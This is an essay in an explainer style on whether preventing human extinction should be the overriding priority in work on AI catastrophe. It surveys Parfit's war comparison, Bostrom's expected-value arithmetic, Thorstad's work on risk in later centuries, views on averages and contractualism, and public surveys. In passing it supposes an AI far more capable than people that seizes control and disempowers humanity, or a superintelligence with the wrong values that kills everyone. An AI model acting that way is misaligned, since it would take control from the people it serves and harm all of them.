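# Whether Preventing Human Extinction Should Be the Overriding Priority in Work on AI Catastrophe

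## What it means to put human survival first

Human extinction means that no humans are alive and none will exist later. Nuclear war or an engineered pandemic might cause it, and over the past two decades a number of philosophers and computer scientists have added advanced artificial intelligence to the possible causes. Many of them put preventing extinction before preventing any other outcome, and a 2023 public statement called for making it a global priority to reduce the risk of extinction from AI.

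The strongest version of putting human survival first is the claim that reducing extinction risk should override other aims whenever they conflict. Some people hold this claim as a matter of principle. Others hold it because, when they multiply the value at stake by the chance of saving it, the result is far larger than for any other aim. Aims can conflict because work on different dangers competes for the same money and researchers' time. They can also conflict because a measure that makes extinction less likely, such as strict central control of AI, may make a lasting dictatorship more likely.

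### Extinction and other catastrophes

Putting human survival first means trying to prevent premature extinction. The philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, rejects the simpler proposal that the catastrophe to worry about is human extinction at any time. Humanity will go extinct at some point whatever anyone does, if only because the universe will eventually run down into a state that supports no life. If people lasted until then, their disappearance would not be a catastrophe in any sense that could guide a decision. Extinction can only be postponed, and the value of postponing it depends on how many years people gain and what those years are like.

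Greaves also objects to the word "species". It would not be alarming in itself if our descendants slowly evolved into a different species, and it would hardly matter if the Earth were empty because people had moved to other planets. Her amended wording is "the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life". On that wording, the catastrophe would not have happened if machines that thought and felt took over and the last human died, even though humans would be extinct in the plain sense of the word. Two people who both say they oppose human extinction may therefore want opposite outcomes.

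Some disasters that leave people alive would be about as bad as extinction. Greaves lists a war or pandemic after which the survivors live at subsistence level and advanced civilisation never returns, a totalitarian regime that uses technology to rule the whole world permanently, and climate change that reduces how many people the Earth can support for the rest of humanity's time on it. The usual term for such disasters is "existential catastrophe", which means an event that permanently destroys most of the value the future could have had. Premature extinction is the standard example.

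To make "most of the value" exact, Greaves works with expected value, the average of the possible outcomes with each one weighted by its probability. Simplified, her test is

E(before) − E(after the event) > α × [E(before) − E(after immediate, painless extinction)]

where α is a large fraction. She suggests that 90% or 50% would both be reasonable. Suppose the expected value of the future is 100 and that of immediate extinction is 0. A dictatorship takes over the world, life under it is worth 5 in total, and there is a 1% chance that it falls and the full 100 comes back. The expected value is now 0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 100, or about 6, so the takeover has destroyed 94% and passes the test at either threshold. A definition that looked only at the best future still possible would miss this case, because the best future is still possible. It is just very unlikely. The test does take for granted that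 premature extinction would be enormously bad, and Greaves says that anyone who denies this will need a different yardstick.

Disempowerment means that humans live on but permanently lose control over their future. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper published by the research group Forethought, gives the example of an AI far more capable than people that takes control, creates a future of almost no value, and conserves *Homo sapiens* much as people have conserved giant pandas. That would be an existential catastrophe without extinction. But disempowerment need not be an existential catastrophe, because much of the future's value might survive if the AI in charge ran things well for people and for whatever other minds existed.

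A lesser catastrophe is one from which humanity recovers, however many people it kills. A pandemic that killed half the world would be a lesser catastrophe if civilisation recovered, and an existential one if it never did. Bare survival may be worth very little. In *‘Humanity’*, Elizabeth Finneron-Burns imagines a disaster that leaves perhaps one man and one woman, who can feed themselves and reproduce but cannot rebuild the population. She says that humanity seems to be over, even though humans still exist. She also imagines a world in which everyone's life is wretched, and suspects that most people would not call that the survival of humanity either.

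### How strong a priority

People who say that survival comes first can mean at least four things. They may mean an absolute rule that no amount of other good justifies passing up even a tiny reduction in extinction risk. They may mean that preventing extinction comes first only because, and only as long as, it has the highest expected value. A weaker position counts extinction as much worse than its death toll alone would suggest, but allows a big enough gain elsewhere to outweigh it. The weakest of the four treats preventing extinction as one aim among several and gives it no special weight.

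Suppose a foundation director has $100 million and two proposals that each cost the full amount. The extinction proposal would lower the chance that AI kills everyone this century by one in a million. The attack proposal would lower, by one percentage point, the chance of an AI-assisted attack on power grids and hospitals that would kill 10 million people but from which the world would recover. With 8 billion people alive, the extinction proposal would prevent 8,000 deaths in expectation and the attack proposal 100,000.

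A director who follows the absolute rule funds the extinction proposal without doing any calculations. She would fund it even if it lowered the risk by only one in a trillion.

A director who goes by expected value also has to count the people who would live later. If each future life counts as much as a death prevented, and humanity's survival would bring a trillion more lives in expectation, one millionth of that is a million lives, which makes the extinction proposal worth about ten times as much as the alternative. If survival would bring only 10 billion more lives, the extinction proposal is worth 18,000 lives, far less than the alternative. The two proposals are worth the same if survival would bring 92 billion more lives.

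Another director might regard human extinction as ten times as bad as the deaths it involves, however long the future might have been. For her, the extinction proposal counts as preventing 80,000 deaths and the attack proposal 100,000, so she funds the attack proposal. If the attack proposal prevented only 50,000 deaths, she would fund the extinction proposal instead. A director who treats preventing extinction as one aim among several counts the extinction proposal as preventing 8,000 deaths, so he funds the attack proposal in both cases.

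| What the director believes | A trillion future lives; attack proposal prevents 100,000 deaths | 10 billion future lives; attack proposal prevents 100,000 deaths | 10 billion future lives; attack proposal prevents 50,000 deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute rule | Extinction proposal | Extinction proposal | Extinction proposal |
| Priority from expected value | Extinction proposal | Attack proposal | Attack proposal |
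| Heavy but defeasible reason | Attack proposal | Attack proposal | Extinction proposal |
| One aim among several | Attack proposal | Attack proposal | Attack proposal |

If the expected-value director's estimate of the future's value is large enough, preventing extinction becomes her overriding priority because no realistic alternative can outweigh it. She then acts just like the director with the absolute rule. Her decisions therefore depend heavily on that estimate, which doesn't matter at all to the other three directors.

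The best-known statement of the priority comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and it covers all existential catastrophes, not only extinction. He wrote that for someone who wants to maximise total wellbeing and is neutral about risk, minimising existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four". He later proposed a rule of thumb, Maxipok, which tells people who pursue the impartial good to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. *Beyond Existential Risk* argues against a sharpened version, which holds that in the decisions that matter most for the long term, any action that is nearly the best overall is also close to the best at reducing existential risk. People disagree about how much Bostrom's rule commits anyone to. One commenter on a companion post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Against Maxipok*, objected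 more strongly to the post's framing than to the paper's, because the paper openly replaces the original rule with a more precise principle.

### Going extinct and being extinct

Whether extinction deserves extra weight depends on what is bad about it. Émile Torres, a philosopher and historian of the subject, distinguishes the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct. A nuclear war and a worldwide decision to have no more children would be very different processes, but they would lead to the same state.

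Torres sorts the main positions by whether they hold that extinction is bad apart from how it comes about. On the equivalence view, extinction is bad only because of how it happens. Extinction through war would be terrible because billions of people would be killed, but if everyone freely chose to be childless and nobody suffered for it, there would be nothing to regret. On the further-loss view, even extinction through voluntary childlessness would be a disaster, because extinction is also bad for what is lost afterwards. Derek Parfit's comparison of a war that kills 99% of people with one that kills everyone is the most famous argument for this view.

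Pro-extinctionists think the end of humanity would, in at least some form, be better than its continuation. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, cites David Benatar, who thinks that coming into existence always harms the person who comes to exist, and Todd May, who takes seriously the idea that extinction would be better because of what people do to animals. Some technologists are also pro-extinctionists because they would like machines to succeed us. Most pro-extinctionists agree with everyone else that a violent extinction would be dreadful.

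Much of this rests on a disagreement about people who do not exist yet. On the total view, one outcome is better than another if it contains more total wellbeing, whoever has it. A happy life that never begins is therefore a loss, and extinction could mean trillions of them. On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist anyway. People who never exist are not worse off for it, so their absence is not part of what makes extinction bad. The total view leads to the further-loss view if future lives would be good on balance, while person-affecting views tend to support equivalence. But these positions do not always line up this way. Finneron-Burns discusses Johann Frick, who values humanity for its own sake, for its languages, art and sense of history, and thinks this gives us reason to prolong humanity but not to increase the number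 of people.

Many people are drawn to the procreation asymmetry, the view that adding a miserable life makes the world worse but adding a happy one does not make it better. This seems to favour extinction, since any long future will contain some miserable lives and the happy ones would not offset them. Mogensen argues that this inference fails, building on an example of the following kind. Ann could live alone at a wellbeing of 5, she could live at 5 alongside Ben, whose life is barely worth living at 1, or they could both live at 4. The third outcome is better than the second because wellbeing is equal and the total is higher. By the asymmetry, the second is no worse than the first, since it only adds Ben's life. The third therefore cannot be worse than the first, even though Ann has lost something and the only other change, adding Ben, is supposedly neutral. This means neutral additions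 can cancel out something bad, so the happy lives of the future might cancel out the miserable ones. Mogensen adds that neutral additions can also cancel out good things, which makes it hard for a believer in the asymmetry to show that survival is better than extinction.

### What has to last

Arguments about survival also rest on persistence assumptions, premises to the effect that something lasts. Three of them are easy to run together.

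One assumption is that humanity will last a long time if it survives now. Suppose inspectors shut down an AI system in 2040 that would have killed everyone. They gave humanity another million years if it survives that long, but only a century if an engineered virus kills everyone in 2140. Those who expect a long future often rely on what Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, calls the time of perils hypothesis, which says that the risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives this period. Thorstad traces the idea to the astronomer Carl Sagan.

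Another assumption is that the effect of saving humanity will last. Suppose a treaty halves the yearly risk from AI and lapses after twenty years. The habits and institutions it created might keep the risk down, or the risk might return to its earlier level, in which case the treaty made only those twenty years safer. Rethink Priorities' *How bad would human extinction be?* uses "persistence" to mean how long the effects of an effort to reduce risk continue, and its estimates depend heavily on persistence. Thorstad asks whether institutions founded today to fight these risks will still exist, or have successors, millions of years from now.

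It is easy to assume, without noticing, that preventing extinction once removes the danger for good. Mogensen compares extinction to the death of a young pedestrian who steps in front of a bus. To see what she lost, we imagine that the accident never happened, not that she survived it with injuries that killed her a few weeks later. He recommends measuring the loss from extinction in the same way, by imagining its cause gone as completely as possible. That is a reasonable way to measure how bad extinction would be, but anyone who uses the result as the value of a particular treaty has assumed that the treaty removes the danger permanently.

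The remaining assumption is that human affairs must go on. It is more a habit of planning than a forecast. A committee in charge of recovery after a nuclear war would set targets for grain, electricity and births, but would probably never discuss whether people should have children at all. A review in the New Statesman describes the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's argument that people constantly rely, mostly without noticing, on the belief that human life will continue after their own deaths. *Philosophy for an ending world* removes that belief by imagining a world that will end in two hundred years whatever anyone does. In *A good exit*, Toby Handfield starts from the fact that *Homo sapiens* will not exist forever, and asks how the species should end and what reasons there are, if any, to delay its end.

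## A war that kills 99% of people and one that kills everyone

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Peace is the best of these and extinction the worst. Parfit asked whether the gap between peace and the 99% war is bigger than the gap between the 99% war and extinction. He expected most people to say the first gap is bigger, but he believed the second was "very much greater".

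In a world of 8 billion people, the 99% war kills 7.92 billion, and the war that kills everyone kills only 80 million more. Parfit still thought the difference between the two wars was greater than the difference between peace and the 99% war, because of how long humanity's future could be. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2012) quotes him as saying that the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, while civilisation is only a few thousand years old. If that whole possible history were a day, everything so far would take up a fraction of a second (about 0.4 seconds, taking five thousand years out of a billion). If some people survived the war, humanity could still have the rest of that history.

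Parfit thought two quite different groups should agree with him. Classical utilitarians would regret the loss of future people's happiness. Others care little about the sum of happiness but a great deal about science, art and moral progress, and they should expect the greatest achievements in these areas to come in later centuries.

The comparison takes for granted that the survivors recover. Let N be the number of future lives that peace would secure, and r the chance that the survivors of the 99% war rebuild and get that future after all. If a missing life counts the same as a death, the expected losses are:

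- from peace to the 99% war: 7.92 billion + (1 − r) × N
- from the 99% war to extinction: 80 million + r × N

If recovery is certain, the gap between a war that kills 99% of people and extinction is larger than the gap between peace and that war once N exceeds 7.84 billion, which is fewer people than are alive today. If N is enormous but recovery has a 90% chance, the gap to extinction is only about nine times as large as the other. At 50%, the two are about equal. Below 50%, the war that kills 99% already causes most of the expected loss, and Parfit's answer is wrong even for a utilitarian.

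Parfit also assumed that the future would be good. Mogensen points out that Parfit returned to this question only briefly and inconclusively in 2011, in the last book he published in his lifetime. Parfit leaned towards thinking that future history would be worth it, but wrote only that our descendants "might" make the future very good. Others doubt it. The philosopher Paul Taylor remarked that the likely response to human extinction, from the standpoint of living things as a whole, would be a hearty "Good riddance!"

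### Bostrom's arithmetic

Bostrom turned Parfit's comparison into a calculation. He assumed that lives usually have significant positive value and that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one. He also assumed that it makes no difference when a life is lived, or whether the person already exists or will exist only because of what we do now. He then supposed that a billion people could live sustainably on Earth for the billion years it stays habitable:

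1 billion people × 1 billion years ÷ 100 years per life = 10^16 lives

That is more than a million times the number of people alive today. One millionth of one percentage point is 10^−6 × 10^−2, or 10^−8. Lowering the risk of existential catastrophe by that much, say from 10% to 9.999999%, is therefore worth

10^−8 × 10^16 = 10^8 lives

or, as Bostrom puts it, a hundred times the value of a million lives. The foundation director in the earlier example could lower the risk of extinction by one in a million. With 10^16 lives at stake her grant is worth 10 billion lives, and the alternative of preventing 100,000 deaths is hardly worth discussing.

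Bostrom called this his most conservative estimate because it leaves out space settlement and minds that run on computers. Including those, he arrived at 10^52 lives. He gave that figure a 1% chance of being right and concluded that reducing the risk by one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point would be worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives, or 10^20 lives. His own inputs give 10^30, ten billion times more, but the error makes no difference to his conclusion. That is a reason for suspicion as well as confidence, since a conclusion that stays the same after an error of that size doesn't really depend on the estimates. Bostrom acknowledged in a footnote that extremely small chances and infinite values raise unsolved problems.

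He used the calculation to argue for maxipok, the rule of thumb that people should minimise the chance of existential catastrophe. He said that the rule could not be absolutely valid, because there are other moral ends, but that altruism is scarce, so people should direct it where it does the most good. He also distinguished maxipok from maximin, the rule of choosing the action with the best worst case. Some risk of extinction always remains, so a follower of maximin would have to act as though extinction were coming, and might as well enjoy the time left.

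On this view, even a very large ordinary good matters mostly for its side effects. Bostrom suggested that if someone saved a billion lives, any resulting rise or fall in total existential risk would almost certainly matter more than the lives themselves.

By the same calculation, the loss would be nearly the same 10^16 lives if humanity survived but was permanently stuck in a state worth close to nothing.

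The weakest input is that number, because it is how many people could live rather than how many we should expect to live. If a humanity that survived this danger had only a one in a million chance of surviving for the full billion years, and otherwise soon died out, the expected number would be about 10^10, and Bostrom's tiny cut in risk would be worth about 100 lives. Thorstad challenges this step by objecting that later centuries may be just as dangerous. Bostrom can reply that even a small chance of 10^52 lives more than makes up the difference, but his argument would then depend on space settlement and digital minds.

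### Average wellbeing in a crowded universe

Bostrom's calculation adds up lives. Tarsney and Thomas (2024) showed in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* that even people who think average wellbeing is what matters mostly can't ignore it if the average covers everyone who has ever lived, including animals. Without that broad average, such people would seem free to ignore it, because a larger population need not have a higher average.

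One of their examples, with some numbers filled in, shows why. Ten billion people each have a wellbeing of 1. We can either raise them all to 2, or leave them as they are and create 100 billion new people at 1.5. If nobody else has ever existed, the average is 2 in the first case and about 1.45 in the second. Someone who wants the highest average should help the existing people, however many new people we could create instead.

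Now suppose that 10 trillion animals lived earlier, with an average wellbeing of 0. Raising the existing people's wellbeing gives an average of about 0.002, and creating the new people gives about 0.016, so the best choice switches to creating the new people. Total wellbeing is 20 billion in the first case and 160 billion in the second, and dividing both by nearly the same huge number gives the larger total the higher average. In this example, 4.3 billion background lives are enough to cause the switch.

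Tarsney and Thomas proved the general result. As the population that our choice doesn't affect grows, ranking outcomes by average wellbeing comes to agree with adding up

(w − c) for each life

where w is the wellbeing in that life and c is the average wellbeing of the unaffected population. They proved the same for theories on which each extra life adds less value than the one before. Many egalitarian theories also turn into sums, with extra weight for people who are badly off.

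Tarsney and Thomas found one exception among the theories they studied. It ranks people from worst off to best off and gives each person a constant fraction of the weight given to the person before. When the background population is large, the theory implies that adding one excellent life, just below the best that already exist, can make things so much worse that no number of even better lives could compensate. Tarsney and Thomas call this crazy, and it is hard to imagine anyone adopting the theory to avoid Bostrom's argument.

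Their theorem matters only if the real background population is large. They estimated, conservatively, that 100 billion wild mammals have been alive at any time since the dinosaurs died out 66 million years ago, and that a tenth of them died each year. That makes 6.6 × 10^17 mammals in total. If we count mammals for less because they have short lives and few neurons, the figure drops to about 10^13, a thousand times the present human population. Counting all vertebrates equally gives at least 5 × 10^20.

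They then calculated how much the present generation should give up to make catastrophe less likely. They assumed 10 billion people alive now with a wellbeing of 1, 10^17 possible future people with a wellbeing of 2, a background average of 0, and a 50% chance of catastrophe. The table converts their results into the cut in risk that would justify everyone alive losing 1% of their wellbeing.

| Background population | If average wellbeing matters | If we add up (w − c) |
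|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 200 | 1 in 2 billion |
| 10^13 | 1 in 400,000 | 1 in 2 billion |
| 10^20 | 1 in 2 billion | 1 in 2 billion |

Even with the smaller of the two background populations, someone who cares about averages should accept a real sacrifice for a very small reduction in risk. They would fully agree with the additive theory only if the background population were much larger than the future population.

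A defender of averages could count only those whom our choices can still affect, which would exclude the ancient mammals. Tarsney and Thomas answer that this abandons the aim of making the world as a whole better. They also show that two people who shared this view but acted at different times could together produce an outcome that both considered worse than another they could have produced. Both are fair points. It is still strange that the importance of human survival should depend on how many mice lived 50 million years ago, but this comes from caring about averages.

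The result widens the support for Bostrom's argument, but it doesn't prove that survival is good. If future people would be worse off than the average creature in the background, each of them counts as a loss, and the same mathematics implies that causing extinction is enormously important. The theorem also doesn't apply to person-affecting views, on which the absence of future people is not a loss.

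### Reasons that do not count future lives

Mogensen observes that billions of people will die even if humanity survives, many of them horribly and too soon. Unlike in an extinction, others will outlive them. Some philosophers think this matters for reasons unrelated to how many others there are.

The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas argued in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979) that nobody may ever gamble with humanity's existence. People may gamble with their own lives, and political leaders must sometimes gamble with the lives of others. But an individual's right to choose death, if there is one, does not extend to humanity as a whole. Jonas thought that humanity has an unconditional duty to exist, which it does not owe to future individuals, since people who never exist have no rights. He allowed that leaders might take desperate risks to avert a supreme evil, but not to achieve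 progress, however splendid, because people can live without the highest good. For the same reason, he thought that predictions of doom about new technologies should weigh more than predictions of bliss.

Jonas's absolute version of the priority has an advantage over Bostrom's because it does not depend on the future being long or pleasant. But his rule gives no guidance when every option carries some risk of extinction. Suppose a government must decide whether to build a powerful AI system that might destroy humanity but might also prevent a pandemic that would otherwise do so. Either choice puts human existence at stake, so the government has to compare the probabilities of the two dangers, which Jonas wanted to avoid.

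A different approach starts from what it means to value something. The philosopher G. A. Cohen argued that we have reason to keep valuable things that already exist, even when we could replace them with something slightly better. Someone who destroyed a good painting to make room for a slightly better one would misunderstand part of what it means to value paintings. In *On the survival of humanity* (2017), Johann Frick similarly argues that if humanity is valuable for its own sake, the right response is to try to sustain it.

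Conservation explains Parfit's verdict quite naturally. If 99% of a language's speakers die, the language is severely endangered, but if the rest die too, it is gone, and anyone who valued it has lost something beyond the lives of those last speakers. A conservationist can say the same of humanity without taking a view on how long it would have lasted or whether creating happy people is good.

It is unclear how strong this reason is. Few people who love a language would let a thousand strangers die to save it. Humanity is presumably worth far more than one language, but Frick's argument doesn't establish how many lives its survival is worth, so it supports a strong reason much better than an overriding one. It is also unclear what we are supposed to conserve. Finneron-Burns notes that Frick leaves open what the survival of humanity consists in, and that people often speak of humanity as if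 it were a corporate body separate from its members. Mogensen adds that someone who wants to conserve humanity will probably define it by its likeness to people now living. Descendants with very alien minds and bodies would then count as a loss, even if they flourished in the vast numbers that Bostrom values.

### Counting only the victims

People who hold the equivalence view reject Parfit's answer. They think extinction is exactly as bad as the way it comes about, and that nothing is lost after the last death because nobody is left to lose it. The gap between the 99% war and extinction is therefore 80 million more deaths and whatever those people suffer, which is about a hundredth of the gap between peace and the 99% war. They can add that the last people alive might suffer especially badly from knowing that nobody will follow them, an idea Samuel Scheffler has developed.

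The equivalence view is simple and keeps attention on people who can be hurt, but it gives an awkward answer in a slight variation on Parfit's case. Suppose one war would kill everyone instantly, and another would kill 99% of people slowly, by radiation sickness, after which the survivors would rebuild. If a slow death is even 2% worse than an instant one, 7.92 billion slow deaths are worse than 8 billion instant ones. Someone who holds the equivalence view should therefore prefer the war that ends humanity. A determined defender will accept this and say that our reluctance comes from sentiment about the species. Most people will probably find preferring extinction here harder to accept than the claim that extinction is a loss beyond the harm to those who die.

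Extinction is still a major concern on the equivalence view. *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (Torres, 2025) considers how people with each of the main views would judge a superintelligence with the wrong values that wiped out humanity. On the equivalence view, this would be dreadful simply because it would kill 8 billion people against their will. Cutting its probability by one percentage point would prevent 80 million deaths in expectation, which is reason enough to put preventing it near the top of any list of priorities. The equivalence view's priorities differ from Bostrom's mainly when the available reductions in risk are tiny.

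Finneron-Burns gives a related reply based on contractualism, T. M. Scanlon's theory that an act is wrong if any principle permitting it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. People can reject a principle only for reasons of their own, such as the burdens it would place on them. People who never exist bear no burdens, so the billions of missing lives do not help to explain why causing extinction would be wrong. The end of civilisation helps to explain it only through its effects on people. On this view, causing extinction would be wrong because it would kill people early, cause them pain, or leave them knowing that humanity was ending.

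Beard and Kaczmarek, in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, object to the assumption, which she shares with Frick, that merely possible people cannot be harmed by not existing. If they are right, possible people might have a claim to be born. That would repair the case against extinction, but it would also seem to mean that couples who decide not to have children owe an explanation to every child they could have had.

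Contractualists face another difficulty because they compare complaints one by one. A woman killed in the 99% war has the same complaint as a woman killed in the war that kills everyone. Unless contractualists find some way to let numbers count, they will struggle to explain why even the extra 80 million deaths make the larger war worse. Parfit also asked how bad the outcomes are, whereas Finneron-Burns asks what makes it wrong to cause them. Someone could agree with her that preventing people from being born doesn't wrong them and still think the world would be much worse without them.

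### What people say when asked

Parfit's guess about most people turned out to be right. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) put his comparison to the public. They replaced the war with an unspecified catastrophe, and 99% with 80% so that recovery would seem more plausible. Participants first ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked them in that order, from best to worst, then said whether the difference between the first and second or between the second and third was greater. The researchers randomly assigned people to different versions of the question. In one the victims were zebras, and in another the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them. In a third, participants were reminded that humanity could recover and have a long future unless everyone died.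 In a fourth, they were told that this future would be very long and better than today in every way.

The table gives the share of people who thought the gap between the partial catastrophe and extinction was the greater one. The last column covers those who named reducing existential risk as their most important cause.

| Version | UK public | US public | Oxford students | Risk reducers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
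| Plain | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Very long, very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

The UK experiment had 1,251 participants and the US one 855. Schubert and colleagues concluded that people think mainly of the immediate victims and neglect the long term. The reminder roughly doubled the share who agreed with Parfit, but half of the British participants and three-fifths of the Americans still disagreed with him after reading it, so neglect of the long term cannot be the whole explanation. Many may doubt that the future will be good, which would explain why describing a wonderful one had the largest effect. Even then, a quarter to a third still disagreed. The sterilisation result is less certain because the difference from the plain version was not statistically significant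 in the US. Only 28 risk reducers answered the plain question about gaps. A third of the Oxford students in the plain version never reached that question because they had not ranked the outcomes as expected.

Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked directly about priority rather than repeating the three-outcome question. In two American surveys and one Chinese survey, between 66% and 70% of participants said that extinction in the next hundred years or so would be bad. In one of the American surveys, 63% agreed that reducing the risk should be the very highest priority of governments and society. Another American sample, asked to rank reducing the risk against seven other issues, put it sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of transport and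 car crashes.

They also asked how likely extinction would have to be this century to deserve top priority. The median American answer was 30%, while the median estimate of the actual likelihood was 5%. In China the figures were 40% and 15%. The researchers tried to shift these views in two experiments. In one, some participants first considered a danger to a single city of a million people, which lowered the median threshold for human extinction from 20% to 9.5% but did not change their spending priorities. In the other, people took a short course in expected value, which lowered their estimates of how likely extinction was but changed neither their thresholds nor their priorities.

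Bostrom would regard a threshold of 30% as far too high. The respondents may be bad at handling large numbers, and the inconsistency between 63% agreement and sixth place suggests that many hadn't thought the question through. But they might also care more about people who already exist, or doubt that money would help. Coleman and colleagues say that their studies can't determine which explanation is right.

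### From "uniquely bad" to "overriding"

Suppose Parfit is right, and the gap between the 99% war and extinction is a million times the gap between peace and that war. Priorities depend on how much of a loss we can prevent as well as on its size. If the director's $100 million lowered the risk of extinction by one in a trillion instead of one in a million, then even with 10^16 future lives at stake it would be worth only 10,000 lives. She should spend the money on preventing the attack on power grids and hospitals, which would save 100,000. Nobody can measure changes in risk this small, and a badly chosen project could easily raise the risk by more than a good one lowers it.

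A large future raises the value of survival, and also of any other improvement that would last as long. If a political settlement made this century improved each of 10^16 future lives by 1%, the gain would equal 10^14 lives, a million times the value of Bostrom's reduction in extinction risk of a millionth of a percentage point. *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that such opportunities exist, because values and institutions could become locked in during this century.

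Morality also limits what anyone may do for the sake of a good outcome. If a government could lower existential risk by one millionth of a percentage point by letting a million innocent prisoners die, Bostrom's figures would value the benefit at a hundred times the lives lost. He does not recommend such a trade, and his rule, which he meant as a guide for altruists choosing between good projects, does not require it. Anyone who wanted to turn that rule into a priority that overrides everything would have to show that it overrides the prisoners' rights too.

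## Surviving this century when later centuries are dangerous too

Suppose a programme of inspections, treaties and safety research would cut this century's risk of human extinction by a tenth but leave the risk in later centuries unchanged. Bostrom valued a cut in risk by the number of people who could live if humanity survived. If later centuries are dangerous too, most of those people may never live, even if the programme works.

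Thorstad works out how much this matters in *High risk, low reward*. He grants the total view and the use of expected value, so people who share Bostrom's ethics can't dismiss his result on ethical grounds. He starts from a simple model by the philosopher Toby Ord. Every century of human life has the same value, v, and carries the same risk of extinction, r. A century counts only if humanity gets through it, so this century contributes v(1 − r) in expectation, the next contributes v(1 − r)², and so on:

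v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

At a risk of 20% per century, the whole future is worth four centuries like this one. At 0.1%, it is worth 999.

If humanity gets through this century, it has the century itself, worth v, and then faces the same prospects as before, worth v(1 − r)/r. Together these come to v/r. A programme that cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, raises the chance of getting through by fr. The gain is therefore

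fr × v/r = fv

and the risk has cancelled out. A higher risk gives the programme more danger to remove, but it also shortens the future that the programme might save, and by the same factor.

With r = 20% and f = 10%, the programme lowers this century's risk from 20% to 18%. Surviving the century is worth 5v, so a reduction of 2 percentage points gains 0.1v, a tenth of one century's value. Halving this century's risk would gain 0.5v, whether it fell from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. Even eliminating it would gain only v.

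Now suppose that the risk is 20% this century and 0.01% in every century afterwards. The later centuries are worth 0.9999v/0.0001, or 9,999v, so getting through this one is worth 10,000v. The programme still raises the chance by two percentage points, and its value is now

0.02 × 10,000v = 200v

That is two thousand times as much for the same programme against the same danger. The two cases differ only in what happens after the programme ends.

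The foundation director with $100 million faces a smaller version of this choice. Her extinction proposal would lower the risk of extinction this century by one in a million, and the attack proposal would prevent 100,000 deaths in expectation. Suppose 8 billion people live in each century, each for a hundred years. If the risk stays at 20% per century, getting through this century secures 40 billion lives in expectation. The extinction proposal would save a millionth of that, or 40,000 lives, so a director who goes by expected value would fund the attack proposal. If the risk falls to 0.01% per century after this one, the extinction proposal would save 80 million lives in expectation, and she would fund it instead. She would make that switch at any later risk below 8% per century.

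The other three directors make the same decisions as before, because their reasons don't depend on how long humanity will last. At a constant 20% risk, the director who regards extinction as ten times as bad as its death toll gives it more weight than the total view does.

A cut of two percentage points, like the programme's, would still be worth $100 million to all four directors because of the deaths it would prevent among people alive today.

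### How soon the danger has to pass

Under the time of perils hypothesis, the danger may last for several centuries before it falls. Thorstad calculated the value of a 10% cut in this century's risk if the 20% risk continues for different lengths of time. The table gives his results in multiples of v, with a column added for a danger that ends with this century.

| Risk per century afterwards | 1 century of danger | 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
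|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 20 | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 200 | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

The value falls quickly because humanity has to survive every dangerous century before it reaches the safe ones. Thorstad compares someone with a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend with someone who faces the same daily chance for a year. The first person should spend a lot on surviving Saturday, but the second will almost certainly die within the year and would do better to enjoy the remaining days.

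People who think the risk is high often want to spend more on reducing it, and they are right to if they mean this century's risk and expect later centuries to be safe. In the example with a later risk of 0.01%, the programme would gain only about 2v if this century's risk were 0.2% instead of 20%. But if they think the risk is high because technology keeps getting more powerful, their reasoning suggests that later centuries will be dangerous too, which makes surviving this one worth less.

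Thorstad also looked for ways that survival could have astronomical value without assuming that the danger ends. One is for later centuries to be better than this one. If value grows in proportion to time, so that the tenth century from now is worth ten times as much as this one and the hundredth a hundred times, the programme gains 0.5v at a constant 20% risk. It gains 4.5v if value grows with the square of time, and 60.5v if it grows with the cube.

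A faster jump in value would make far more difference. A commenter on the forum version of Thorstad's paper objected that a civilisation using much more of the sun's energy could be worth over a billion times as much per century as ours. If every century after this one were worth a billion times v, the programme would gain about 80 million v, even with the risk stuck at 20%. A pessimist could therefore also reach Bostrom's conclusion this way, but value would have to jump enormously within the few centuries that humanity can expect to last. Thorstad doubts that expansion into space would begin so soon, and points out that demographers expect the population to shrink.

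The programme's effect might also last. If it cut the risk by a tenth in every century for ever, it would gain only five-ninths of v, because humanity would still face an 18% risk each century. A treaty that abolished all risk for a thousand years and then lapsed would gain 10v. An action's value becomes very large only if it permanently removes nearly all the risk. A cut of 99.9% in every century would be worth about 5,000v. Some people expect advanced AI to reduce the risk in roughly this way.

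### Aligned AI as a way out

One commenter on Thorstad's paper argued that an aligned AI, meaning one whose goals match what people want, would block threats from misaligned AI. He also argued that AI police could enforce a ban on weapons of mass destruction for billions of years, and he expected cheap detection and sterilisation to protect people from engineered diseases. He thought civilisation was more than 50% likely to reach such a state if it survived.

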